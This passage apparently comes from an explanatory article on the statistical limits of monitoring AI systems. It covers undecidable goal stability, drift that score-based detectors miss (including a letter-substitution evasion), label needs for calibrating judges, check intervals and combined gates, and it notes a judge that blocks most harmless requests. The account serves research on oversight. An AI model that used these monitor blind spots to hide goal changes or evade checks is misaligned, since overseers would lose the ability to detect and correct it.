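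They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. An agent could, for example, run another program in the background and switch goals if that program ever stops. Predicting the switch would require predicting whether an arbitrary program stops, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s is impossible in general. This limit matters less for a working monitor because it concerns an unlimited future and all possible systems. Simulation can check any fixed number of steps for the systems in the proof.

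### Drift that the monitor's score hides

Sometimes the record contains the evidence, but the monitor discards it. Many drift detectors reduce each input to a single score and test whether the scores still look normal. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, studies detectors that bet against the hypothesis that there is no drift, much as Cao and colleagues' auditor bets against a certificate. If the inputs are independent and a shift doesn't change the distribution of scores, no betting strategy based on those scores can detect it.

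The demonstration used a classifier trained on handwritten digits, with its confidence in its best guess as the score. An ordinary switch from digits to letters quickly raised the evidence of drift. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit with a letter chosen from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The evidence stayed as low as it had been for digits, even though every input was now a letter.

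A detector with a different score might have caught the switch, because the images themselves were plainly different. The ideal score compares how likely an input is after the change with how likely it was before, but computing it requires knowing the change in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores, each designed to detect a change that engineers particularly fear. An attacker who knows the scores can still look for changes that none of them would detect.

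No choice of score can detect drift if the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change. In a recession, for example, borrowers with the same incomes and debts as before may default more often. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated this by changing only the recorded outcomes of loans. Every monitor that worked without those outcomes showed exactly zero change. The test guaranteed this result because the monitors' inputs were identical, but the same thing would happen in a bank.

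### What outside labels can still guarantee

Labels from outside the record make probabilistic guarantees possible again. Zhang and colleagues' limit on false alarms requires at least one true label at every step. Rival methods that use no labels must assume that the deployed model's confidence is well calibrated, and Zhang and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to validate.

Limiting how often a judge misses violations requires examples that people have already labelled as violations. Ray describes how to use these to set the judge's threshold so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen target, provided that future violations resemble the examples. With *n* examples, the method adds about 1/(*n* + 1) to the observed miss rate as a safety margin. A 5 per cent target therefore needs at least 19 examples, even if the judge catches all of them.

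At the 5 per cent target, the method required all 23 judges that Ray tested to block everything. The data contained only 35 violations, and each calibration used half of them. With only 17 or 18 examples, even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. The results at the 10 per cent target are more informative about the judges themselves. One judge missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless requests.

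Long tasks need many more labels if the risk is limited at each step separately. Keeping the risk for a 100-step task below 5 per cent then requires a target of 0.05 per cent per step, which takes at least 1,999 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this stricter target but requires labels for whole tasks.

An operator may also want confidence in one particular judge, not just in the average over calibrations. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that a judge must reject all of about 59 separate failing tasks to show that its false-acceptance rate is at most 5 per cent. The result applies only to the model and settings tested, so changing either means testing again.

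Labels can also determine how often to check a long task. In an example from Li and colleagues, each unit of an agent's work has at least a 95 per cent probability of being correct if the earlier units were correct. The probability that 13 units in a row are all correct is then at least 51 per cent. If an outside check after every 13 units corrects 99 per cent of errors, the chance that at least one check in a 100-unit task leaves an error behind is at most 3.8 per cent. Both the 95 and the 99 per cent figures must be measured against a trusted reference.

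These guarantees are averages or limits over many cases. They can't settle whether the alias led to the wrong service in one particular run.

### More than one gate

Wan and colleagues' theorem covers a single gate on the only path to action. They say the risk calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels. This is difficult because what one gate's observations reveal about the state may depend on what another gate would have allowed, including in situations that never arose. Supervisory control has the same problem when several supervisors each observe part of a machine. Separate gates can also approve actions that are harmful only in combination, such as two payments that each fit an agent's budget but together exceed it.

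If several monitors share a gate that admits only the actions they all certify, a non-viable action gets through only when every monitor has wrongly certified it. The combined set is therefore at least as sound as the best monitor's, even if their errors are correlated, but it is smaller, so the fallback takes over more often. If the gate instead admits any action that at least one monitor certifies, the failure rates can add up. Similarly, a slow supervisor above a fast gate can remove actions from the gate's set without weakening the guarantee, but it needs a guarantee of its own if it can overrule a refusal.
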